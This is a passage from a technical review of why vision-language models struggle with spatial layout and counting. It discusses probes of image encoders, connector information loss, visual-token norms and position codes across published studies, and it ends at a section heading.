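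Several results suggest that the language model loses its place in the grid. In both open-weight models, accuracy falls towards the right and the bottom, which the models write last, although it recovers a little near the end. Using ten colours instead of three raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in writing out 6 × 6 grids from 69.6% to 82.2%, while its encoder probe's accuracy on 48 × 48 grids fell from 72.3% to 54.4%. If the encoder set the limit, more colours should have hurt both. *Grid2Matrix* suggests that a more varied pattern helps the model keep its place by providing landmarks.

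The size of each network matters in the same way. Qwen3-VL-32B has the same type of encoder as the 8B model but a larger language model, and it gets 62.4% of the cells right at 12 × 12, compared with 35.0% for the 8B model. InternVL3.5-38B has a much larger encoder than the 14B version (6 billion parameters against 300 million). Its probe accuracy at 64 × 64 is higher (73.3% against 69.3%), but its written accuracy at 12 × 12 is lower (39.6% against 46.2%).

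### Patch borders and blind spots

The probe also fails on the densest grids, and the pattern of its errors shows what the encoder does not keep. Both encoders divide the image into 32 × 32 patches, so each cell of a 32 × 32 grid fills exactly one patch. In a 48 × 48 grid, a cell is two thirds as wide as a patch, so a patch border cuts through the middle cell of every three in a row. Counting both directions, borders cut through five ninths of the cells. In a 64 × 64 grid, four cells share each patch.

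*Grid2Matrix* sorted the cells in grids near 64 × 64 by whether they lay inside a patch, touched its border or crossed it. Accuracy fell in that order. This explains the odd result that grids of 62 × 62 or 65 × 65 score higher than 64 × 64. At 64 × 64 every cell touches a border both horizontally and vertically, while in the misaligned grids some cells lie inside a patch and raise the average.

The 64 × 64 scores are also less impressive than a comparison with 33% suggests. If each patch vector held only the most common colour among its four cells, a probe that gave this colour for all four would be right on 59% of the cells. InternVL's 69.3% is somewhat better than that, but Qwen's 54.8% is worse, so Qwen's score is no evidence that its encoder keeps the layout inside a patch. The probe may underrate the encoder here, however, because it applies the same classifier to all four cells, whose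 inputs differ only in how much of the neighbouring patches the interpolation mixes in. A probe with a separate output for each corner of the patch might recover more.

The probes fail more often at certain places in the image, and these blind spots stay in the same places when the grid size or the number of colours changes. Many of the blind spots in Qwen3-VL-8B are already present in SigLIP2, the image encoder that the Qwen team started from. The smaller encoder in Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B has fewer blind spots and scores higher at 48 × 48 (81.6% against 72.3%). This may be because the larger encoder's design was optimised for 14-pixel patches and then adapted to 16-pixel ones.

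Training inside a VLM improves the encoder considerably. The researchers probed each encoder before and after this training:

| Encoder | 32 × 32 before | 32 × 32 after | 48 × 48 before | 48 × 48 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.4 | 100 | 57.9 | 72.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 100 | 100 | 70.9 | 98.8 |

The perfect scores at 32 × 32 therefore don't apply to every model. LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder stays frozen while the rest of the model trains, so it never gets this improvement.

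### Answering from the encoder alone

Coloured cells are an artificial test. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared encoders with full VLMs on six tasks, mostly with photographs. They connected each of four frozen encoders to the language model Vicuna and trained only the connector, so each VLM contained the same encoder they tested alone.

In the three matching tasks, one image has a marked reference point and a second image has four candidate points. The direct readout takes the patch vector at each point and, without any training, picks the candidate whose vector is most similar to the reference point's. Only the depth task required training. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to predict a depth map from the encoder's vectors, then compared the average depth inside two boxes to find the nearer object.

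| Task (accuracy in %) | CLIP alone | VLM with CLIP | DINOv2 alone | VLM with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of two similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Same point under new light or viewpoint | 53.2 | 18.1 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Part with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Nearer of two objects | 85.2 | 62.3 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Same art style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
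| Odd object out, seen from several angles | 50.3 | 32.8 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

Averaged over the four encoders, the VLM scored 15 to 45 points below its own encoder, depending on the task. The VLMs often did no better than with a blank image. The VLM with CLIP scored 29.7% on the first task with the images and 29.8% without them. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, was the best encoder on five tasks but never produced the best VLM.

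Fu and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. They trained up to ten extra vectors to put in front of the prompt, but this brought only small gains, so awkward wording is an unlikely explanation. The direct readouts also worked on vectors taken from the connector and from most layers of the language model. The gap remained in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model. Fu and colleagues conclude that combining several encoders, as Tong and colleagues had proposed, is unlikely to fix these failures.

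As with the coloured grids, the comparison is uneven. The person who designs the readout knows where the points are and that the most similar patch is the answer, while the VLM has to find the labelled points and work out the matching rule from the question. The gap therefore reflects these extra steps as well as vision.

The encoders were also not strong on every task. On matching parts by function, where guessing gives 25%, SigLIP scored 24.8% and CLIP 29.5%. In InternVL, when the readout could not easily solve a task, the full model could not solve it either. Most importantly, none of the six tasks tests left and right or counting. The closest is depth comparison, where the encoder clearly holds more information than the model uses.

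### Changing the encoder in LLaVA

If the encoder already holds enough information about layout and number, replacing it should change little. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tests four encoders in LLaVA-1.5 7B, keeping the language model, training data and two-stage training recipe the same. Its spatial benchmark scores match those in *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, by Alam and colleagues, to the last digit, so the two papers report the same experiments and count as one piece of evidence.

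| Encoder (accuracy in %) | CountBenchQA | TallyQA | CV-Bench 2D | MMVP | VSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.8 | 70.7 | 49.0 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| SigLIP | 58.1 | 67.2 | 41.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 |
| SigLIP2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| AIMv2 | 73.9 | 71.0 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 56.2 |

CountBenchQA and TallyQA test counting, VSR tests spatial relations, and CV-Bench 2D tests both. The largest effect is on CountBenchQA, where AIMv2 beats CLIP by 27 points. Because the language model is the same, a gap this large suggests that the encoder matters for counting. Alam and colleagues attribute the gap to AIMv2's training, in which the model generates the patches of an image and then its caption, so every patch contributes to the training signal from the start. SigLIP2 adds a comparable objective only in the last fifth of its training. They also suspect that the captions AIMv2 learned from contained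 useful examples of counting.

The other columns are much less favourable to AIMv2. On TallyQA, it gains only 0.3 points. Alam and colleagues write that AIMv2 gives the best LLaVA result on CV-Bench 2D, but in their own results CLIP leads by 49.0% to 46.6%. CLIP also leads on MMVP, the benchmark that Tong and colleagues built from CLIP's failures, where it beats AIMv2 by 19 of 300 images. That margin could be partly luck, but it is no sign that CLIP is the weak point.

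VSR consists of yes-or-no questions, and every encoder scores within seven points of guessing. Qwen2.5-VL scores 89.1% on the same benchmark, so it is not too hard for VLMs in general. A better encoder can't raise a model's score much when the model barely uses the spatial information it receives, so we can learn little about the encoders from this column.

Even the gain on CountBenchQA does not show that CLIP's vectors lacked the counts, because AIMv2 may hold the same information in a form that the language model learns to use more easily. The second stage of training also updated all the weights, and the researchers shrank the images to 256 × 256 pixels, 58% of the pixels that LLaVA-1.5 normally receives. They name resolution as a possible confounder and leave probing the encoders to future work.

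### Can the language model make up for weak features?

The encoder's output sets an upper limit on the visual information available to the language model. But the language model can also work on the visual tokens, so it need not make an error when the encoder leaves some processing undone. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested how much the language model can compensate in VLMs with a CLIP encoder.

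Their task was to name parts of animals and people, such as a cat's tail, in 567 images with 2,840 marked regions. They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of a region and recorded how high the word "tail" ranked among all the words the model knows. The score is

r = 1 − log(rank) / log(size of the vocabulary)

so the top word scores 1. With 32,000 words, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place. The models averaged 0.8 or more without any intervention.

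A tail is hard to recognise without seeing the rest of the cat, so the task is a good test of how patches gather information from their surroundings. Takishita and colleagues blocked attention between the region's patches and the rest of the image, first in the language model, then in the encoder, then in both.

- Cutting it in the language model alone lowered the score only slightly, so CLIP's patch vectors already contained most of what was needed.
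- Cutting it in both networks made the score collapse.
- Cutting it in the encoder alone left a score much closer to normal than to the collapsed one.

The last result means that the language model rebuilt much of the missing context, even though each patch's token can draw only on the tokens before it, which come from the rows above and the patches to its left.

The language model can only partly make up for attention lost in the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, cutting attention in the last 6 of CLIP's 24 layers made almost no difference, but cutting it in the last 12 or 18 lowered the score towards the level for all 24. In BakLLaVA, which has a smaller language model, cutting even the last 6 left a considerable gap. The context that the language model could not rebuild seems to come from roughly the 7th to the 18th layers, because leaving only the first six intact helped hardly more than cutting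 everything. Takishita and colleagues instead conclude that the context that can't be replaced comes from the first six layers.

The study also weakens the older case against CLIP. Takishita and colleagues matched the same regions to words with CLIP's own text encoder, and the results were far worse than those of LLaVA-1.5 13B, which reads patch vectors from the same image encoder. They attribute the difference mainly to CLIP's text encoder, so a test that relies on CLIP's similarity scores can miss information that the patch vectors contain.

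Naming a part is recognition, though, and the experiment did not cover positions or numbers. A language model can infer a tail from the cat around it because it has learned from text which parts cats have. Such knowledge cannot recover the eighth chair in a room if that chair is missing from the encoder's output.

### Distant objects and exact numbers

The tests above mostly use large objects or cells of a known size. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) varied the apparent size of objects by placing them 5 to 50 metres from the camera. They used a driving simulator to produce images that differed in only one respect: whether a pedestrian was present, how many there were, which side of the road one was on, or which way one faced. They then trained linear probes at every layer of five small VLMs,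 one of them in two versions, and tested the probes on streets that were not in the training images.

The probe could read presence almost perfectly by the encoder's middle to late layers. It could not read orientation at any stage from the average of all patch vectors. With separate averages for the left and right parts of the image, orientation and side became readable in some cases, especially at short distances. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the encoder stores such facts in the arrangement of the patches rather than in any single vector. Their term "perceptual failure" covers every fact that a linear probe cannot read, so it is broader than a representation failure, in which the evidence is absent.

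For all the models, the facts became harder to read as the distance grew, partly because distant people take up fewer pixels. The images are 1,920 pixels wide with a field of view of 90 degrees, so a person 1.75 metres tall is about 336 pixels tall at 5 metres and 34 pixels at 50 metres. At 50 metres, the person is also only about 10 pixels wide, less than one patch in Qwen3-VL. In the coloured-grid tests, too, encoders became unreliable on detail smaller than a patch.

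But the probe's design must also account for part of the decline. At full resolution, Qwen3-VL's encoder divides such an image into about 8,000 patches, and the distant pedestrian appears in only a few of them. The probe averages all 8,000 vectors, which dilutes the evidence even if those few vectors contain it clearly. A language model can attend to a few tokens instead of averaging them all, so the decline doesn't measure what the language model could recover.

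Averaging also affects a test of exact numbers. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), researchers trained linear probes on averaged vectors from frozen encoders to predict how much of each colour an image contained. The probes' average error was 0.40 to 0.62, compared with about 0.71 for probes with shuffled labels. They got the complete set of counts right in at most 3.5% of cases, which the researchers attributed to too little training data, not missing information. An encoder with extra training on depth gave better estimates of volume, but its probe never got the full set of counts right. For most encoders, probes for symmetry and for whether parts of one colour were connected performed about as well as probes with shuffled labels.

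On this evidence, encoders reliably hold what a patch shows, whether a nearby object is present and, with a trained readout, which of two objects is nearer. They also keep layout at the scale of whole patches. The scatter-plot probes of Tartaglini and colleagues, for example, recovered coordinates perfectly from three encoders. An encoder like Qwen3-VL's should therefore hold everything needed to count the red dots to the left of the black square, provided that each dot fills about a patch and no two dots share a patch. For objects smaller than a patch, or in one of the blind spots, the encoder's output may lack the necessary information. It is less certain that encoders hold exact totals. A rough quantity is easy to read from an average, but the probes above recovered hardly any exact counts, and AIMv2's gain on CountBenchQA suggests that encoders differ in how usable they make exact counts.

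## Does the connector lose information?

Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder keeps a 32 × 32 grid of colours almost perfectly, yet the whole model can hardly copy a 12 × 12 grid. The probe in *Grid2Matrix* read the vectors before they reached the connector, so the connector could be losing the information. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information connectors lose in LLaVA (an MLP), Idefics2 (a resampler) and Qwen2.5-VL (a merger), using one measure for whole images and another for single patches.

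### Do images keep their neighbours?

The measure for whole images starts by averaging all the vectors of an image into one. For an image x, the researchers list the k images whose averages lie closest to it, once with the encoder's vectors and once with the connector's. The overlap ratio is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

Suppose k = 3, and a photograph's nearest neighbours are images A, B and C before the connector and A, C and D after it. Two of the three neighbours stay the same, so R = 2/3 ≈ 0.67. If the connector left every image's neighbours unchanged, R would be 1.

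On images from three question-answering datasets, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of the nearest neighbours. LLaVA kept at most 61.6%, at k = 100. Li and colleagues summarise the change as 40–60%, but Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90%.

To see whether the change does harm, they used the averaged vectors to search photographs of 200 bird species and measured recall within the first five results.

| Model | Neighbours kept (%) | Recall before the connector (%) | Recall after the connector (%) |
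|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 39 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 11.7 | 26.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours, yet its recall more than doubled. Its connector must have rearranged the information about the birds to make it usable in a simple comparison of distances, since it receives only the encoder's output and cannot add any. Li and colleagues suspect that recall improved because Qwen's encoder kept training along with the rest of the model, while LLaVA's stayed frozen.

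A change in an image's nearest neighbours after the connector is weak evidence that the connector lost information. If three images have embeddings at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. Multiplying every first coordinate by 10 moves the second image to (10, 0), which makes the third the nearest. The first image's neighbour overlap at k = 1 is then zero, but no information was lost, because dividing the first coordinates by 10 restores the original points.

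The ratio also depends on how one compares the vectors. For LLaVA's connector at k = 10, it was 0.55 with averaged vectors and 0.38 with the full set of vectors scaled to equal length. Averaging makes the measure a poor test of layout, because an image with a red dot on the left and a blue one on the right has nearly the same average as its mirror image. A connector could therefore scramble left and right without much effect on the neighbours.

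The geometry of visual vectors can look unchanged even when their content is lost. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) replaced the connector's output with random noise of the same length in 13 models. Accuracy on general image questions fell by 38 to 50 points, but four standard measures of similarity between visual and text vectors inside the language model were almost the same for noise as for real images. The paper attributes this to the language model's weights, which push all tokens towards a few common directions regardless of their content.

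### Can a network rebuild the encoder's vectors?

For single patches, Li and colleagues trained a second network f to undo the connector. It receives the connector's output and tries to predict the encoder's original vector for each patch. The error for the patch in row i and column j is the squared distance between the two:

L(i, j) = ‖ψ(x)(i, j) − f(CONN(ψ(x)))(i, j)‖²

They trained f on photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes. Then they compared the quarter of test images with the highest error to the quarter with the lowest, using CIDEr, which measures how well a generated caption matches captions written by people.

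| Model | Rebuilding network | Average error | CIDEr, highest-error quarter | CIDEr, lowest-error quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | MLP, 27 million weights | 0.087 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| Idefics2 | transformer, 844 million | 0.796 | 40.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | transformer, 843 million | 1.069 | 12.5 | 13.6 |

Li and colleagues also linked the error to wrong answers. They used questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs, with a mask marking the region that holds the answer. In LLaVA, higher error inside that region went with lower accuracy, while higher error elsewhere went with higher accuracy. In Idefics2, higher error anywhere went with lower accuracy. They found no clear relation for Qwen2.5-VL. In one example, LLaVA had to read the fifth number in a photograph and answered "18". The patches showing the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten with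 the highest error in the image.

The researchers rescaled the vectors to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training, so a network that always output the average vector would have an error of about 1. LLaVA's error of 0.087 means that f recovered roughly nine tenths of the variation in the encoder's vectors. f's only input was the connector's output, so that output must contain at least this much of the variation.

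Qwen2.5-VL's reconstruction error is 1.069 on all five datasets, no better than a constant guess. It is more likely that the rebuilding network, f, failed to learn than that the connector erased everything, since the same connector's output was the best of the three for finding birds after projection. Idefics2's error of 0.8 to 0.9 may also come more from f than from the connector. Li and colleagues trained three different networks to rebuild the same vectors from the output of LLaVA's connector. The error on one dataset was 0.050 with the small MLP, 0.064 with a larger MLP and 0.237 with a transformer, so the choice of network alone changed it almost fivefold. The networks for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL were also transformers, which makes the comparison between models unreliable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the connector's losses from the limits of the rebuilding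 network.

The link between reconstruction error and wrong answers also does not show that one causes the other. Small print or a cluttered scene may be hard to reconstruct and also hard for the language model to understand, in which case high error and wrong answers would occur together even if the connector lost nothing. The links are also weak, with a rank correlation between an image's reconstruction error and its caption score of −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2. The study does not include a causal test, which would change the tokens of the badly reconstructed patches and check whether the answer changes.

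For LLaVA, other tests also suggest a small loss. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to classify images from the vectors before and after the connector in LLaVA 13B, and accuracy was less than 2% lower after it. Li and colleagues also trained a network to redraw the images themselves. The pixel error was 0.213 from the encoder's vectors and 0.244 from the connector's, and the outlines were similar. Classifying an image doesn't require information about its layout, though, and Li and colleagues call their redrawing experiment inconclusive.

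### Four patch vectors in one token

A merger has less room to preserve information than LLaVA's MLP. *LaCo* (2025), which proposes mergers inside the vision encoder, describes a merger that joins each r × r block of vectors end to end, turning N vectors of C numbers each into N/r² vectors of r²C numbers each. A two-layer MLP then shrinks each long vector to the width that the next stage needs.

For Qwen2.5-VL, r is 2 and C is 1,280, so four patch vectors form a vector of 5,120 numbers, which the MLP turns into a token of 3,584 numbers. If the MLP were a single matrix, at least 1,536 independent directions in the input would have no effect on the output. Two blocks of patches that differ only along those directions would produce the same token, so the rest of the model could not distinguish them.

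Whether that matters depends on which differences the matrix removes. Suppose two neighbouring patches each contribute one number, 1 if the patch shows a red dot and 0 if not, and the merger can output only one number.

| Left patch | Right patch | Output a + b | Output a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The sum a + b keeps the count but loses the side. The weighted sum a + 2b also reduces two values to one, but it keeps both the count and the side because a and b take only four combinations. Real patch vectors are similarly restricted, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. A visual token in Qwen2.5-VL covers 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values each, or 2,352 values, so its 3,584 numbers are enough to store every pixel. But the token must also hold what the encoder has gathered from the rest of the image.

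Merging patches by averaging their vectors loses the differences between them. *Task-Relevant Null-Space Residuals for Non-Injective Neural Mappings* (2026) points out that copying the merged vector back to each patch's position restores the shape of the grid but not those differences. Joining the vectors end to end instead gives each patch its own place in the input, so training can preserve the differences if the task rewards it.

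For Qwen3-VL, this arithmetic understates what the language model receives, because the extra mergers also supply intermediate encoder features. The visual tokens that *CueClash* probed from layer 4 on therefore contained more than the main merger had supplied.

### Resamplers and the position of objects

A resampler has no fixed link between its outputs and places in the image. *Lost in Space* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether resamplers, then a common connector, kept spatial information. It took the resamplers of two models from 2023, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and trained a linear probe on the output for three tasks. The probe had to predict the coordinates of a region that a phrase described, judge whether a statement about two objects was true (using the VSR benchmark), and tell whether an object lay in a given cell of a 3 × 3 grid.

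Each test was run twice, once with the resampler frozen and only the probe trained, and once with both trained together.

| Task (test score in %) | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, trained | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the described region | 30.3 | 71.7 | 19.9 | 69.3 |
| Judge a spatial statement | 65.0 | 80.5 | 55.7 | 77.0 |
| Match an object to a grid cell | 69.5 | 81.4 | 63.1 | 80.9 |

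Guessing gives 50% on the last two tasks, and people score above 92% on both. The frozen resamplers did worst on what VSR calls directional relations, such as "away from", where BLIP-2's resampler scored 42%. Joint training raised this score to 75%, and raised the score on the group that includes "left of" and "above" from 63% to 78%.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues also tested whether the frozen resamplers' output encoded positions in a form that a linear probe cannot read. With a four-layer probe, BLIP-2's score on finding regions rose only from 30.3% to 34.5%, and its score on spatial statements stayed at 65.0%. Vectors from earlier layers of the resampler did no better. The frozen resamplers did best with large objects near the centre of the image, which suggests that they summarise the main subject and keep less information about what lies at the edges.

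Training the resampler jointly with the probe restored much of the missing information. The resampler gets the image only from the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the positions, and the compressed output must have enough room for them. Pantazopoulos and colleagues conclude that the resampler's design is not the obstacle. They blame its training objectives, matching images with captions and predicting text, because neither requires exact positions. The same explanation fits CLIP. However, joint training made the resampler part of the probe, so the higher scores show what a resampler can learn to pass on, but not that its original output contained the information in a form the probe couldn't read.

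Later work has favoured connectors whose tokens stay tied to locations in the image. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) found that an MLP that merges fixed blocks of neighbouring patches outperformed a resampler. The gap narrowed when both reduced the number of tokens 16-fold, but the resampler never overtook the MLP, even with 16 million training examples. Each of the MLP's tokens comes from one known part of the image, while a resampler has to learn that organisation from data. *QMoP* (2026), which combines several kinds of connector, found that resamplers captured high-level meaning well and that keeping selected patches preserved more local detail. QMoP's overall scores declined gradually as the number of tokens fell from 64 to 4.

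The design of a merger can matter as much as how much it compresses. *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) tested a new type of merger against the standard MLP on general, document and spatial benchmarks. The new merger joined nine patches into each token and averaged 54.85, almost the same as an MLP that joined four (54.93), with fewer than half as many tokens.

Average scores can hide a loss of position information, though. *RVLM* (2026) applied three published methods that drop or merge visual tokens to a model that had kept all its patches. The model largely kept its performance on general image questions but became much worse at pointing at objects, outlining them and estimating depth at a point. General questions may need little layout information. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Qi, Liu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B with the connector's 576 output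 vectors averaged into fewer and fewer tokens. Even with a single token for the whole image, the largest drop on three standard benchmarks was 8.5%.

### Visual tokens that are too long

Qi and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the scale of the connector's output. They measured the length (norm) of the vectors entering LLaVA-1.5's language model for 5,000 captioned images. The lengths were about 10 to 1,000 for visual tokens and about 0.3 to 1 for text tokens.

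Their explanation concerns the position code. The language model's rotary code turns each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the sequence. The score for a pair of tokens before the softmax is

‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos φ / √d

where φ is the angle between query and key after the turn. Qi and colleagues reason that if longer visual tokens have longer keys, their scores would swamp those of the text, so the model learns during training to scale them down. The visual tokens then get small attention weights. The effect of a change in angle on an attention weight α is proportional to α itself, so the model responds less to where a visual token lies.

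To test this, they rescaled the visual vectors to the typical length of text vectors and retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the same recipe. In another version, they also added features from intermediate layers of the encoder. They evaluated the models on a synthetic set of 3,000 questions about coloured shapes and on CV-Bench 2D.

| Test (accuracy in %) | LLaVA-1.5 | Rescaled | Rescaled, with intermediate layers |
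|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all questions | 56.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Synthetic, place in the image | 76.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Synthetic, relation between objects | 36.9 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6 | 59.9 | 58.7 |

Rescaling alone added 2.7 points on the synthetic set and 3.3 on CV-Bench 2D. The smallest gain was on relations between objects, where the model was weakest. The gain on the synthetic set was 80 questions, and Qi and colleagues report only one result for each version, so luck in training may account for some of that gain. Adding the intermediate layers helped more on the synthetic set but lowered the score on CV-Bench 2D. Part of the improvement on the synthetic set probably came from detail that the encoder's last layers had blurred.

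The lengths are well established. *LatentLens* (2026) found that visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens, because of larger values across all dimensions rather than a few extreme ones. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured the average length on both sides of the connector.

| Model | Before the connector | After the connector | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
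| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| Kimi-VL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 |

The explanation is less secure. LLaVA-1.5's language model normalises every vector before computing its query and key, which removes most of the effect of length, so long tokens do not automatically have long keys. *The Unseen Bias* proposes a different mechanism that takes this normalisation into account. Each layer adds an update of roughly the same length C to every token, whatever the token's own length ‖h‖. If ω is the angle between the token and its update, the token turns by an angle θ, where

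tan θ = C sin ω / (‖h‖ + C cos ω)

An update of length 1 (C = 1) at right angles to the token turns a text token of length 1.08 by 43 degrees and a visual token of length 40 by 1.4 degrees. Visual tokens would therefore barely change from layer to layer and would adapt too slowly to match the question. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have the largest mismatch in length between visual and text tokens, did show the largest difference in how fast the two changed. Ovis 2.5, which represents images with a fixed visual vocabulary, is a counterexample. Its visual vectors have an average length of 64, against 1.38 for text, but the two kinds of token changed at almost the same rate.

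The same researchers added a normalisation layer after the connector in a LLaVA-style model. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. But the largest gain, 8 points, was on MMLU, a test without images, so better use of visual positions cannot explain it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the layer alone lowered scores on two general image benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Adding a correction to the training signal turned these drops into gains of less than a point.

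If the mismatch in vector length does harm spatial reasoning, the connector would be making position information harder for the language model to use, not removing it. Multiplying every visual token by a nonzero constant is reversible, so the longer vectors contain the same position information as the shorter ones.

The directions of the vectors may not match either. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that scaling up will not fix this. They found fewer failures in VLMs whose two networks were better aligned. A small connector can still pass a lot of information to the language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trained only a 50-million-parameter MLP between a vision encoder and the frozen 743-billion-parameter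 language model GLM-5.2, and the combined model scored 56.8 on MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge with images.

### Coordinates on both sides of the hand-off

The scatter-plot study by Tartaglini and colleagues probed for the same spatial fact before and after the connector. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply after the encoder. In LLaMA-3.2, accuracy rose gradually through the language model, with a jump after the first layer that reads the image, but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3, it remained fairly high throughout.

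The models' answers followed the same order. When Tartaglini and colleagues asked for the coordinates of every point, InternVL3 was almost always right, even on crowded plots. LLaMA-3.2 fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones, and LLaVA-OneVision from 60% to 20%. When the researchers wrote the correct coordinates into the start of each model's reasoning, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially overall, while InternVL3 hardly changed. The two weaker models could therefore do much of the reasoning once they had the positions. But LLaMA-3.2 did not improve on distances between points, probably because it had trouble with the squares and square roots in the distance formula.

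Supplying coordinates did not help on every task. It lowered all three models' accuracy on questions about correlations, clusters or outliers in plots of 16 to 128 points. An overall pattern may be harder to judge from a long list of numbers than from the image.

The probes do not isolate the connector's effect, however, because they read different kinds of token before and after it. In the encoder, each probe received the vectors of all patches joined end to end, about two million numbers per image in LLaMA-3.2. In the language model, it received only the text tokens of the prompt. These tokens contain no image information until attention adds it, so accuracy has to start low even if the connector passes everything on. The encoder probe can also find positions more easily because it has separate weights for each patch. It only needs to recognise a red square in a patch, since the patch's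 place in the joined vector gives the coordinates.

Low accuracy at the text tokens could therefore come from a faulty connector or from a language model that fails to collect positions from intact visual tokens. Compression probably does not explain the difference between the models. InternVL3 kept the coordinates better even though its connector merges four patch vectors into each token, while LLaVA-OneVision's MLP converts each patch separately. But InternVL3 also receives enlarged crops of the image and has a different encoder, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

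In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team ran a cleaner test by probing the visual tokens of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next directly. To measure fine detail, they used striped patterns and compared the encoder's first layer with the final visual tokens. At the first layer, a linear readout recovered patterns with more than 16 pairs of stripes per token. In the final tokens, the limit was 0.77 pairs, so a pattern that repeated within a single token was no longer readable. The comparison covers both the encoder and the connector, so it doesn't show how much of the loss occurs in each.

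The test for counts used strips ten tokens wide with 6 to 20 objects. A linear classifier given all the final visual tokens identified the right count in every test image. The language model, given the same images, was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27% of the time with ten objects, and never with more. The classifier had only seven possible answers, spaced at least two apart, so it could have succeeded using only how densely the objects filled the strip. Even that rough quantity would have ruled out many wrong answers, and it was still available in the tokens that reached the language model.

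## Which stage supplies left and right?

Direction is harder to trace than a count, because the language model can draw on more than the contents of the visual tokens. When a VLM correctly answers that the red dots are to the left of the black square, the direction could have come from three sources:

- The content of the patches, which can show which way a mug's handle points or a person faces.
- The encoder's position code.
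- The order and position numbers of the visual tokens in the language model. Within each row the leftmost token comes first, and the numbers enter the attention scores.

Flipping the image changes all three at once. To separate them, researchers have to change one and leave the other two alone.

### Removing position information

Qi and colleagues randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5 7B's visual tokens before they entered the language model. Accuracy on CV-Bench 2D fell only from 56.6% to 56.3%, and the largest drop on three other benchmarks was 2.7 points. They conclude that the language model treats an image largely as an unordered bag of tokens. But a model that scores 56.6% may have made little use of position even before the shuffle, and a benchmark can contain shortcuts that let a model answer without using position. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Vision-Language Models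 Get Left and Right?* that the same shuffle sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark without such shortcuts.

In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) disabled position codes in both networks. One of their tests used What'sUp, a set of photographs in which one object is left of, right of, on or under another. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy after they set one part of a position code to zero.

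| Part set to zero (accuracy in %) | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 91.3 | 100 | 83.5 |
| Width numbers in the language model | 60.2 | 90.3 | 98.1 | 79.6 |
| Width code in the encoder | 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.9 | 54.4 |
| Height code in the encoder | 46.6 | 78.6 | 32.0 | 29.1 |

Without the encoder's width code, the model almost never got left or right correct, but it could still recognise objects, since its accuracy on questions about their attributes fell by less than two points. Without the language model's width numbers, answers for "left" even improved.

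The model therefore needs the encoder's code. But this experiment does not show that the model gets left and right from the code, because setting the code to zero also lowered the score for "on" by 64 points, and that relation has nothing to do with width. A stronger test would reverse the direction the code indicates and check whether the answer reverses too.

### Mirroring the code and leaving the pixels alone

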